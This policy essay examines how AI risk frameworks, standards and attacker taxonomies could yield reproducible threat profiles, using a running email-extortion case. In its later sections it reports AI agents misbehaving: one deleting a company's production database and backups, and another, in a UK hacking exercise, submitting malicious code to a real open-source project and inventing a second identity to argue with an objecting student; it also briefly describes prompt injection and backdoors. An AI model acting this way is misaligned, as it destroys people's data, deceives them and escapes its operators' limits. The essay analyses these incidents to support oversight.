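The EU code of practice requires a company to report the dates of a serious incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. These are most of the entries in a threat profile. The code doesn't list what a scenario must contain, but a company that used the same headings for its scenarios could compare the chain of events it predicted with the one that happened.

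The code requires the company's risk modelling to build on its scenarios and use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", but it does not specify any methods. The state of the art also changes, so complying with the code might lead a team in 2025 and another in 2026 to use different methods.

The company then estimates the probability and severity of each harm. It may express the result as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, in words or numbers. The code's examples include "moderate", "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. A reader can't tell whether one company's "moderate" agrees with another's "unlikely" and "high" without knowing what each company means by those words.

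Even with the numerical format, two teams could record the same estimate while holding very different views of the threat. Suppose both estimate a 1 to 5 per cent chance of €10 million to €50 million in damage. The expected loss is €100,000 at the low end of both ranges and €2.5 million, 25 times as much, at the high end.

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company defines tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, so that a second team could rerun the tests and see which tier the model falls into, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company also adds a safety margin for uncertainties, such as the chance that its testers failed to draw out the model's best performance. The company chooses the size of the margin, and that choice can decide the outcome. If a tier begins at 50 per cent of tasks solved and the model solves 42 per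 cent, a margin of 5 points keeps the model below the tier, but a margin of 10 points puts it in the tier.

The code is most exact about reporting. Before release, the company gives the AI Office a Model Report that describes:

- the versions on sale, how they differ, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message);
- how the company conducted and scored each evaluation, and how it drew out the model's capabilities;
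- the risk estimates, with a comparison between the model with its safeguards and the model at full capability;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Five samples help a reader understand a test but can't replace rerunning it. If a model does something dangerous once in 100 attempts, five random samples have only a 4.9 per cent chance of including an example (1 − 0.99⁵), though the AI Office can ask for more samples.

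The company must also give independent evaluators access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. With that access, a second team could run its own tests on the same model. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outline of a company safety framework, based partly on the code, that includes maintaining scientific standards for "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". As with NIST's draft on misuse, though, making the tests reproducible doesn't ensure that different teams would choose the same scenarios.

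The code specifies two of the six points that a procedure has to fix, the system version and the record. It partly fixes the evidence by giving a minimum set of sources that the company must take into account, but it does not rank them or set a cut-off date. A company following the code names threat actors when it plans its defences against theft of the model, but the code sets no tiers of skill or money for people who misuse the model. It leaves the stopping rule, the rating scale and the test of agreement to the company.

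There is already evidence that this discretion makes assessments hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report by specialists in AI safety, governance and biosecurity, found that companies' evaluations of biological risk differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats. Biological weapons are one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, so this is where the code should have been most likely to produce comparable results. The report recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological misuse, and a specified response for each capability threshold. Some of its recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised code.

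### A European standard, still in draft

Samwald and colleagues state that following the code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the law. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, a company is presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. The European Commission has not yet requested any such standard for general-purpose models.

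The European Commission has requested standards for what the EU AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit. Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

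The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. It went out for comment in May 2026, and iTeh's catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, gives March 30, 2027 as the publication date. The German standards body DIN, in its own entry, *AI Risk Management* (2026), listed a comment period that ran until November 11.

CEN and CENELEC (2025) have temporarily allowed AI standards to skip the formal vote if the result of the comment stage is positive, with any comments deferred to the next version. If prEN 18228 skips the vote, an ambiguity that a reviewer has already spotted could remain in the first published edition. In late November, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how such standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

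The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. Its definition of severity does not imply a numerical measure. The draft requires a written test plan and a file of risk management records, but it also repeats a standard ISO note that procedures "can be documented or not", and a second team would struggle to follow an undocumented one.

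How the draft applies to the extortion case is uncertain. It covers intentional misuse that is reasonably foreseeable, which includes the extortion. But it defines harm as damage to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights, so lost money counts only if it can lead to one of those. Team A might conclude that the standard doesn't cover the $20,000 stolen from a firm, while Team B might record the same event as a serious harm, arguing that the threats injure the bookkeeper's mental health.

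### How state laws give these documents force

US state laws can attach legal consequences to voluntary documents. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models) to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The framework must also cover how the developer incorporates national and international standards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

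This gives a company a reason to be vague. If it promises to run 500 specified requests before every release and runs 400, anyone with the records can show that it broke its promise. Almost nobody could show that it broke a promise to evaluate fraud "as appropriate". The specific promise is far more useful to a second team, but it is also more likely to lead to a fine.

Texas and Colorado instead offered legal protection to firms that follow a recognised framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, gives a defence to a firm that discovers its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk management framework. Colorado's AI act, as first passed in 2024, offered a defence to firms that found and cured a violation and complied with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.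 Colorado's legislators postponed the act in 2025, and a firm hoping to use that defence should check that it is still in the current text.

Both defences depend on a firm adopting a framework, so two firms could both qualify even if they rate the same threat differently. A court would have to decide what "substantially complies" means for a document that NIST designed to be flexible.

### Twelve company frameworks, scored

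Stelling and colleagues, all at the non-profit SaferAI, examined how much the companies commit to in their published frameworks. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Each criterion had a checklist and a score from 0 to 100 per cent.

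Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so closing much of the gap doesn't require new science. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and scores reflect what companies have published, which may be less than they do in private. The study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

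The companies scored poorly on risk modelling, the part closest to threat profiling. Meta received 41 per cent and xAI 31 per cent, and the other ten companies ranged from 4 to 29 per cent. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. Meta's included widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams, which is close to the extortion case, and xAI broke the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models, so an outside team had no ratings to reproduce.

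The companies that did give numbers gave different ones. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. A cyberterrorist attack on a power grid that cost $20 billion and killed nobody would exceed xAI's threshold but be well below OpenAI's. Neither company stated what probability of such harm it would accept.

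Some frameworks also tie a company's standards to its competitors' behaviour. Anthropic wrote in its framework that it might lower its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent ones. A competitor's release could therefore suddenly change an assessment. The AI Office has since told signatories of the EU code that these clauses apply only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German trade-press article.

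The scoring study includes a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with a score can find exactly where. One researcher made the initial scores for three of the groups, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This made the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show whether two people starting from scratch would reach the same ones.

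The difference could be large. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25 per cent) and "moderately addressed" (50 per cent) isn't always sharp. If a second scorer chose the lower mark on a quarter of the criteria, and the criteria had equal weights, the total would fall by 6.25 points. That would be enough to move G42 from third place, at 24 per cent, to just below the median. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which is another reason for an independent team to repeat the scoring.

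Scores can depend even more on the evidence considered than on who does the scoring. Stelling and colleagues considered only the frameworks, and gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, took account of wider safety practices and gave Google DeepMind the same score but Meta only 5 per cent.

### Are the standards made for the wrong kind of AI?

Ziosi and colleagues argue that the gaps exist partly because existing AI risk standards, including ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, mainly address narrow systems and were largely developed before general-purpose AI emerged. They also see two other kinds of problem: a lack of scientific consensus, and a failure to apply methods on which experts already agree.

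The argument is strongest on scope. Safety standards start from a product's intended use. For a tool that ranks job applications, an assessor can infer from this who could be harmed and roughly how. The intended use of a general-purpose model doesn't narrow the risks in the same way, since the model can write a recipe, a contract or a threat for the same account. The European draft of May 2026 still begins risk identification with the intended purpose, followed by foreseeable misuse. That suits the high-risk systems it covers, but would leave an assessor of a chatbot with an enormous list of uses and misuses.

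The EU code is a good test of whether narrow origins are the main obstacle to reproducible profiles, because its drafters had only the most advanced general-purpose models in mind. It does much better on scope, since its four specified risks and capability tiers give assessors a starting point that doesn't depend on intended use. But it does no better on rating, because a company still chooses its own scale, margin and number of scenarios, much as it would under ISO 31000, which wasn't written for AI. A likelier explanation than narrow origins is that drafters of both kinds of document wanted to leave room for judgement.

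The table leaves out the state laws because they rely on frameworks that companies or standards bodies write.

| What a procedure must fix | ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEC 31010 | prEN 18228 (draft) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System version and boundary | Scope and context, as the organisation sets them | Scope of the management system, as the organisation sets it | Outside its purpose | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Versions on sale, system prompt and test methods |
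| Threat sources | General guidance; no tiers of attackers | Left to the organisation's process | Depends on the technique | Hazards, including intentional misuse | Actors named for model theft; no tiers for misuse |
| Routes to harm and when to stop | An identification step; no stopping rule | Left to the organisation's process | A choice of techniques | Risk scenarios, with examples in an annex | Four specified risks; "appropriate" scenarios |
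| Evidence | The organisation chooses | The organisation chooses | Depends on the technique | Test results and information from use | A minimum set of sources; no ranking or cut-off date |
| Rating rule | Likelihood and consequences; the organisation's criteria | The organisation's criteria, applied consistently | A choice of techniques | Probability and severity; the provider's criteria | Probability and severity in any adequate format; the provider's tiers |
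| Record and test of agreement | Records; no test of agreement | Records open to audit; no test of agreement | No test of agreement | A risk management file; no test of agreement in its list of contents | A detailed Model Report; no test of agreement between profiles |

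## Describing the system and the source of the threat

Both teams in the extortion case could settle the first two of the six points, the system and the threat source, by filling in a form before they discuss any harm. The developer can look up nearly all the system details. The attacker is harder to describe because nobody knows before a model's release who will misuse it.

### What belongs in the system description

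The form must include the model's version and settings, the tools it can use and its permissions for each, the safeguards, the means of access, the users and the boundary of the assessment. Changing any of these can alter the profile, even if the model stays the same.

The means of access can matter more than small differences in capability. A company that offers a model through its own interface can monitor its use, update the filters and close accounts. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can copy and modify the model, and the company can't take it back. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, notes that OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biology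 knowledge. A profile that recorded only capabilities would barely distinguish the two models.

Suppose a filter in the extortion case catches 2 per cent of threatening emails, and the company closes an account the first time the filter catches one. A gang then has only a 1.8 per cent chance of writing 200 emails from one account (0.98²⁰⁰). If the gang runs downloaded weights instead, it has no account to lose. The entry for users also matters, because if anyone can open an account in two minutes under a false name, the gang will lose about four accounts while writing its 200 emails, which is a nuisance but won't stop it.

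The model's tools determine which parts of the crime it can carry out. If it can only write text, the gang has to choose a firm and send the emails itself. With web search, the model can find out who handles the firm's money, and with an email account it can send the threats and answer replies overnight.

The description of an AI system in a threat profile needs a separate entry for permissions. In May, an AI agent at PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database along with its backups. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the company's chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. The same model with the same tools might have done no damage if it had needed that confirmation.

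Some tools can also change without the developer noticing. Many agents connect to tools through programs called MCP servers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 67 per cent of the MCP servers analysed by the security company Ox Security ran on the tool publisher's own machines, where nobody else could verify the code. A second team trying to reproduce a threat profile could therefore have the same model but a different version of the tool. Recording the date and saving the tool's replies during the original test would at least help the second team notice the difference.

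The form should record the settings actually in force, which may differ from those in the test plan. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the models' instructions described an offline simulation, but the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Anyone filling in the form from the plan would have wrongly written "no internet access".

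The choice of system boundary can change a result by a factor of ten. If the model writes a usable threat in 90 per cent of attempts and the product's filter lets a tenth of those through, a team that assesses the model alone records 90 per cent, while a team that includes the filter records 9 per cent.

NIST is coming to favour fuller records of this kind. In its report on a May 2026 workshop, it highlighted the need for detailed records of models, data sources, agents, infrastructure, identities and third-party dependencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. "Identities" here include the accounts and credentials an agent uses to act.

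### How twelve developers describe attackers

AI 800-1 requires a named actor in each threat profile, but developers describe actors in very different ways. Zhang examined the safety policies of the twelve frontier developers that had published one by April 2026 and collected every description of an attacker who might use a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

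Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, gave one of the most exact descriptions of an attacker in its 2024 policy. In it, an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate spends three months and $1 million on computing to break critical infrastructure. Another team could design a test from this description. For biological and similar weapons, however, the policy describes the attacker only as a non-expert or an expert.

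Other developers use much less specific labels. Google DeepMind refers to "well-resourced state actors" and Meta to "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors", but neither phrase includes a sum of money. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in these areas.

Even when companies explain their labels for actors' skill levels, the labels don't match. Microsoft gives an education in science or engineering as its example of a medium-skilled actor. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A recent biology graduate would probably count as medium-skilled at Microsoft and as a novice at OpenAI. An OpenAI finding about "novices" might therefore concern the same people as a Microsoft finding about "medium-skilled actors".

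Zhang's survey covers only published descriptions, and some of these companies may use fuller ones internally. The survey shows that developers of downloadable models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have published very little about attackers, even though they can't withdraw a model after releasing it.

### Why results for different attackers don't compare

Suppose a model produces a working attack in 3 per cent of attempts. An attacker who can make five attempts has a 14 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97⁵), and one who can make 100 has a 95 per cent chance. Two laboratories could test the same model, assume different attackers and report 14 and 95 per cent. Both figures would be correct, but a reader who saw only those figures would think the laboratories had tested different models.

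Another problem with measuring marginal risk is that attackers start from different levels of skill. For example, if a model raises amateurs' success at email extortion from 2 to 10 per cent of attempts, and practised fraudsters' success from 20 to 22 per cent, a laboratory that recruits amateurs will report a gain of eight percentage points, while one that recruits fraudsters will report two. Zhang describes such comparisons as measuring change from different baselines.

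A shared way of describing attackers would help, but Zhang's own comparison with company ratings suggests a limit. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared environmental, social and governance ratings of companies from six agencies and found correlations between agencies of 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in which attributes the agencies rated accounted for 38 per cent of the divergence. If attacker profiles diverge for similar reasons, a common list of attributes would remove well under half of the disagreement. Removing most of the rest would require clearer rules for rating each attribute.

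### Six attributes and their tiers

Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The letters in the table stand for the attributes.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces | Runs and controls its own copy | Builds workflows around models | Alters model weights | Goes beyond what the field thought possible |
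| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None that is relevant | Knows concepts and can follow protocols | Some expertise; can plan an approach | Works and solves problems independently | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation (C) | One person or a small cluster doing everything | A few people with an informal leader | Leaders and defined roles | Central command | An institution that preserves its knowledge |
| Infrastructure (I) | Publicly available resources | Restricted resources that someone else controls | Its own purpose-built resources | Large, lasting facilities | No fifth tier |
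| Money (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000 to $50,000 | $50,000 to $1 million | $1 million to $10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

An attacker's profile is a vector, an ordered list with one tier from each row. The scheme allows 12,500 combinations (5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5). A team that is unsure or wants to cover several attackers can give a range, such as T1–T3 for anyone who takes a month or less.

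Zhang based some tiers on theory and others on data about real attacks. The knowledge tiers draw on research into how people acquire skills, including practical skills that are hard to learn from a book. The organisation tiers build on a study that sorted 254 terrorist groups by leadership, division of labour and command. The money tiers rely mainly on a study of forty terrorist plots in western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks, which cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, fall in tier F3.

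The time tiers rest on two sources that measure different things. A study of terrorism in the United States recorded how long attackers planned, with usable information for 272 of its 1,360 cases. The security company Mandiant recorded how long intruders stayed inside a computer network before being detected, a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges the mismatch and treats both sources only as rough guides. It could matter a good deal in a case where a criminal spends three months preparing an intrusion that lasts two days, because Mandiant's figure would not include the preparation.

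The scheme has the least data for its highest funding tier, which Zhang calls preliminary. That tier's main historical example is the nerve gas programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which cost about $69 million. The shortage of data matters little for extortion by email, but a developer worried about state actors would be relying on the least certain part of the scheme.

### Coding the extortion gang

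One of Zhang's two worked examples, a group of five people with an informal leader and a plan for quick profits, fits the running case fairly well. Zhang codes it as [S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2]. According to the tier definitions, the group can build automated workflows around a model, knows the basic concepts of its crime, controls its own infrastructure, has between $50,000 and $1 million, and spends between a day and a week on an operation.

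A second team working from Zhang's description of the gang might not arrive at this vector. Zhang describes the gang's fluency with AI as "intermediate", but Intermediate is Zhang's name for S2, and S3 is Advanced. The gang also rents its infrastructure, whereas I3 requires infrastructure that the attacker owns or controls, and commercially available computing belongs in I1. The other example, a radicalised graduate researcher, has little experience with AI beyond consumer chatbots and seems to belong in S1, but Zhang codes this person as S2.

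By this reading, three of the twelve codes in the two examples don't match their descriptions. Zhang may have meant "intermediate" in its everyday sense and may have had unstated reasons for the other two codes, but a second team would have to guess.

Zhang assesses the scheme against thirteen conditions for a good taxonomy, including that it should be concise and that its tiers shouldn't overlap, but reports no test in which several people code the same attackers independently. Zhang concludes that the scheme meets all thirteen conditions, but the suggested headcounts overlap, since a gang of four fits both C1 ("two to four") and C2 ("roughly four to twelve"). Assessors can resolve that case by asking whether the gang has a leader, but they would need similar tie-breaking rules for the other attributes.

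For the extortion case, the simplest solution is to give both teams the vector and the meaning of each tier, so that neither has to derive the vector. The teams would then at least be assessing the same gang, but a tier can still be too wide. F3 covers a twentyfold range of budgets. If one attempt at an attack costs $10,000, a gang at the bottom of F3 can afford five attempts and a gang at the top can afford 100. With a 3 per cent chance of success per attempt, their chances of succeeding at least once are 14 and 95 per cent, as for the two attackers in the earlier example. The procedure should therefore specify a budget, such as $100,000, along with the tier.

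Zhang designed the scheme for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, so its definition of domain knowledge doesn't cover fraud. A gang that knows nothing about hacking might still know a lot about how to frighten people. Before using P2, the teams need to agree on which knowledge it refers to, such as how small firms approve payments or how to launder money.

### Ready-made levels, labels and motive

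Zhang drew partly on an older, simpler scale. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defined five levels of attacker in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on preventing model theft. The first three levels are amateurs, opportunistic professionals, and criminal syndicates and insiders. The top two are for institutions with strong cyber capabilities. Each level combines people, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. The second level, for example, is one person proficient in information security with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. The fifth is roughly 1,000 leading experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

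A single number from one to five is easy to compare, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* reuses the scale, matching five levels of security to the five levels of attacker. But a real attacker may be strong in one respect and weak in another. The extortion gang has more people and money than RAND's second level, but less time. Team A might put the gang in level two because it is in a hurry, while Team B puts it in level three because it is a criminal group. Zhang's vector would show where the gang is strong and where it is weak.

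Security teams also use STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format maintained by the standards body OASIS for exchanging information about cyberattacks. According to Zhang, it has twelve types of threat actor, such as "criminal" and "terrorist", seven roles, and seven levels of sophistication, from "none" to "strategic". Both teams would probably label the extortionists "criminal", but agreeing on that label wouldn't help them much, because it fits both a lone teenager and an international syndicate.

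Unlike Zhang's vector, STIX covers an attacker's motive. Anomali's *Supported Attributes for STIX Entities* lists fields for an actor's goals and for primary, secondary and personal motivations. Zhang's scheme measures only attackers' capabilities, so Zhang mentions motive in the accompanying description instead.

Two attackers with identical vectors can have different motives, which affects both the harm and its likelihood. A gang that wants money will probably give up on a firm that can't pay. A business rival with the same skills and budget might want the firm to close, and keep sending threats whether or not anyone pays. A procedure could add motive to the vector as a seventh entry, chosen from a short fixed list.

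Motive is harder to observe than money or headcount. An earlier version of STIX from OASIS covered "presumed intent" alongside historically observed behaviour, but before a model's release there may be no behaviour from which to infer intent. It is better to give both teams the same assumption about motive than to have each team estimate it.

### When nobody gave the instruction

All of these schemes assume a human attacker, but an AI system can itself be the source of the threat. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), NIST's request for information about AI agents covered models that undermine security without having been compromised. A model can do this through specification gaming, for example, where it meets the literal terms of a goal in a way its operator didn't want.

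On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named such events "SI control incidents" (SI is short for "super intelligence") in their ten voluntary practices. According to National Law Review, an SI control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures meant to set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised messages to outsiders.

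An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. Actions that an attacker induces therefore count as instructed. An attacker can induce them through prompt injection, by hiding commands in material the agent reads, such as a web page, or through an intentional backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears.

The rule separates cases that may look identical to the victim. Suppose a small firm receives a threatening email that an AI agent sent:

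- A gang told the agent to send it.
- The gang hid the command in a web page, and another customer's agent read the page and obeyed.
- A customer asked an agent to collect an overdue invoice, and the agent threatened the firm without anyone suggesting it.

The gang is the threat source in the first two cases, and the AI system is the source only in the third. With this rule, neither team would count the second case twice, once as the gang's work and once as the agent's.

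In the TechRadar article, an executive at the security company Mitiga treats the exclusion of attacker-induced actions as a blind spot for companies that agents might harm. This is a reasonable complaint about guidance on handling incidents, but a set of threat profiles can avoid the gap by giving the attacker a separate profile.

The other objection is harder to answer. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust argued that the distinction is difficult to apply because investigators often don't know an agent's intent during an incident. They know which account it used, what permissions it had and what it did. Teams that write a profile in advance can stipulate the source of the threat. But if they use past incidents to estimate likelihood, they have to decide which incidents count and add a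 category for those whose source is unknown.

The words "significant" and "implicit" also leave room for disagreement. At PocketOS, the agent had permission to delete things, but nobody had told it to delete the database. Team A could argue that it broke no control, and Team B that every operator implicitly expects its backups to survive. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also recommend that operators define each agent's security boundary and scope of action. If PocketOS had included "never delete production data" in that definition, the teams would not have had this disagreement.

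MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a two-part update to its incident-response guide. The first part would cover cybersecurity incidents, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Grouping misuse with malfunction may suit people responding to an incident, but an extortion gang and an agent that deletes a database still need different threat profiles.

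### Describing an AI system as a source

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents full internet access for a hacking exercise. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), one agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, mistakenly concluded that it could gain control of a target in the exercise by infecting a real open-source project. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and submitted malicious code. When a student objected, the agent argued with him and used a second invented identity to support the first. The project's developer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

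Zhang's attributes describe this agent poorly. The published accounts mention no money of its own, so it would probably be F1. The incident lasted from July 25 to July 28, which makes it T2. Those two codes would also describe an amateur with no money and only a few days to spend. The agent's organisation is difficult to code at all, because one agent was posing as two people, and an operator can also run many copies of a model at once.

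Motive is no more useful, because the agent was trying to complete the exercise AISI had set and would have had the same goal if it had stayed within the rules. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* also reports that AISI can't yet establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Two teams asked to rate its intent would therefore have to guess.

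Four other attributes would give the teams more to observe:

- Access: the accounts, tools, data and networks the agent can reach, and which irreversible actions it can take without confirmation.
- Autonomy: how long it works and how many actions it takes between human checks, and whether it can start other agents.
- Capabilities: what it can do in tests of the relevant tasks, such as writing malicious code or persuading a stranger.
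- Observed tendencies: how often it has taken uninstructed actions, and under what conditions.

The first two come almost entirely from the system description, and an operator can change them in an afternoon. At PocketOS, access alone turned what would have been a failed routine task into the loss of a database. Capabilities replace Zhang's entries for skill and knowledge. Tendencies partly fill the role that motive has for a human attacker, but they are based on a count of what the agent did.

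An incident count means little without the test conditions. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that AISI found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. Lebanon24 cites another laboratory's disclosure of six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is about 1,900 times the second.

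The two groups may have counted different things as incidents, and their tasks surely differed. AISI had also deliberately disabled some of the model providers' safeguards, and wrote that its design choices and configurations had to some degree "enabled the behavior", according to SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests*. AISI's figure is therefore not an estimate for ordinary products. If a team took 8.2 per cent as the rate for a customer-service agent with no web access, it could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Running 122 tests of its own might not help much, since they would almost certainly miss behaviour that occurs once in 23,500 runs.

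## Listing the routes to harm and checking that the list is complete

Once both teams have the same description of the system and the attacker, they have to work out how the attacker could use the system to cause harm. AI companies mostly do this by asking people. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that some leading developers' safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but don't describe a systematic way to identify hazards.

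Security and safety engineers have more systematic methods, which differ mainly in where the analyst starts. The methods are easier to compare if the extortion case is divided into four general steps: choosing targets, writing a convincing message, gaining access to someone who can release money, and obtaining payment. A method suits this case if it would lead a team to identify all four.

### Six prompts and a diagram

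STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, is named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can then prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one shouldn't have). The analyst draws a diagram of the system's parts, the data that flows between them, and the trust boundaries, where data crosses from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. The analyst then checks whether each of the six threats could occur at each point in the diagram, and lists the possible threats by their place in the system.

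*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) gives each of the six STRIDE categories an AI counterpart. Tampering, for instance, becomes data or model poisoning, and elevation of privilege becomes "alignment bypass", which means getting a model to ignore its safety training. An analyst using the method maps the data flows, applies the six categories at each boundary, draws trees of possible attacks and chooses safeguards by risk score. The analyst must mark "probabilistic trust boundaries" on the map, but the paper doesn't define the term, so two teams could mark different ones.

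Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried the method on one chatbot in a test environment. They ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and the prompts' success rate fell from 80 to 15 per cent after they added safeguards. The safeguards evidently worked against those prompts, but the result doesn't show that the list of threats was complete or that another analyst would have written the same list. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their risk scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement, and they plan a study with several assessors, as other researchers have done for the original STRIDE.

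STRIDE-AI fits the extortion case poorly. If the model refuses to write a threat and the gang persuades it to comply, the analyst can record an alignment bypass. But if the model writes a polite, frightening letter without refusing, nobody has tampered with or bypassed anything in the company's system, and none of the six categories would help the analyst identify the extortion.

### Catalogues of known techniques

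An analyst can instead start from a list of what attackers have already done. The best-known list for AI is ATLAS, maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base that draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security researchers. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's short-term goals. The analyst goes through the techniques and lists those that could work against the system. Another team can then compare its own list entry by entry. Some researchers also compute risk ratings from ATLAS.

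A catalogue can't include a technique that nobody has tried or published. ATLAS reduces this problem by including techniques that have worked only in research, which it labels "feasible". However, it covers only deliberate attacks. Kressel and colleagues note that accidental threats can have similar consequences and also need attention.

The catalogue also changes quickly. The September 2025 edition contained 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with industry contributed more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. It adds that the project's latest phase ended with the April 2026 updates and that ATLAS is now released monthly. Two teams that start six weeks apart could therefore use different lists, so the procedure should name the edition.

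ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, so it has little to offer on extortion by a paying customer. *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a newer MITRE catalogue of the techniques that criminals use in online financial fraud, fits the case much better. Its seven tactics run from reconnaissance to monetisation, according to Help Net Security's *MITRE releases a shared fraud-cyber framework built from real attack data*. SecurityWeek describes monetisation as turning what the criminals have compromised into usable value, which corresponds to the last of the four steps.

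None of the seven tactics specifically covers writing the message, which is where the model may help most, so one team might put it under "resource development" and another under "initial access". F3 also includes a technique only if a financial institution can see its effects during the incident, and its first edition covers fraud as banks experience it. A bank that sees the money leave can't see the gang repeatedly asking a chatbot for a more frightening draft.

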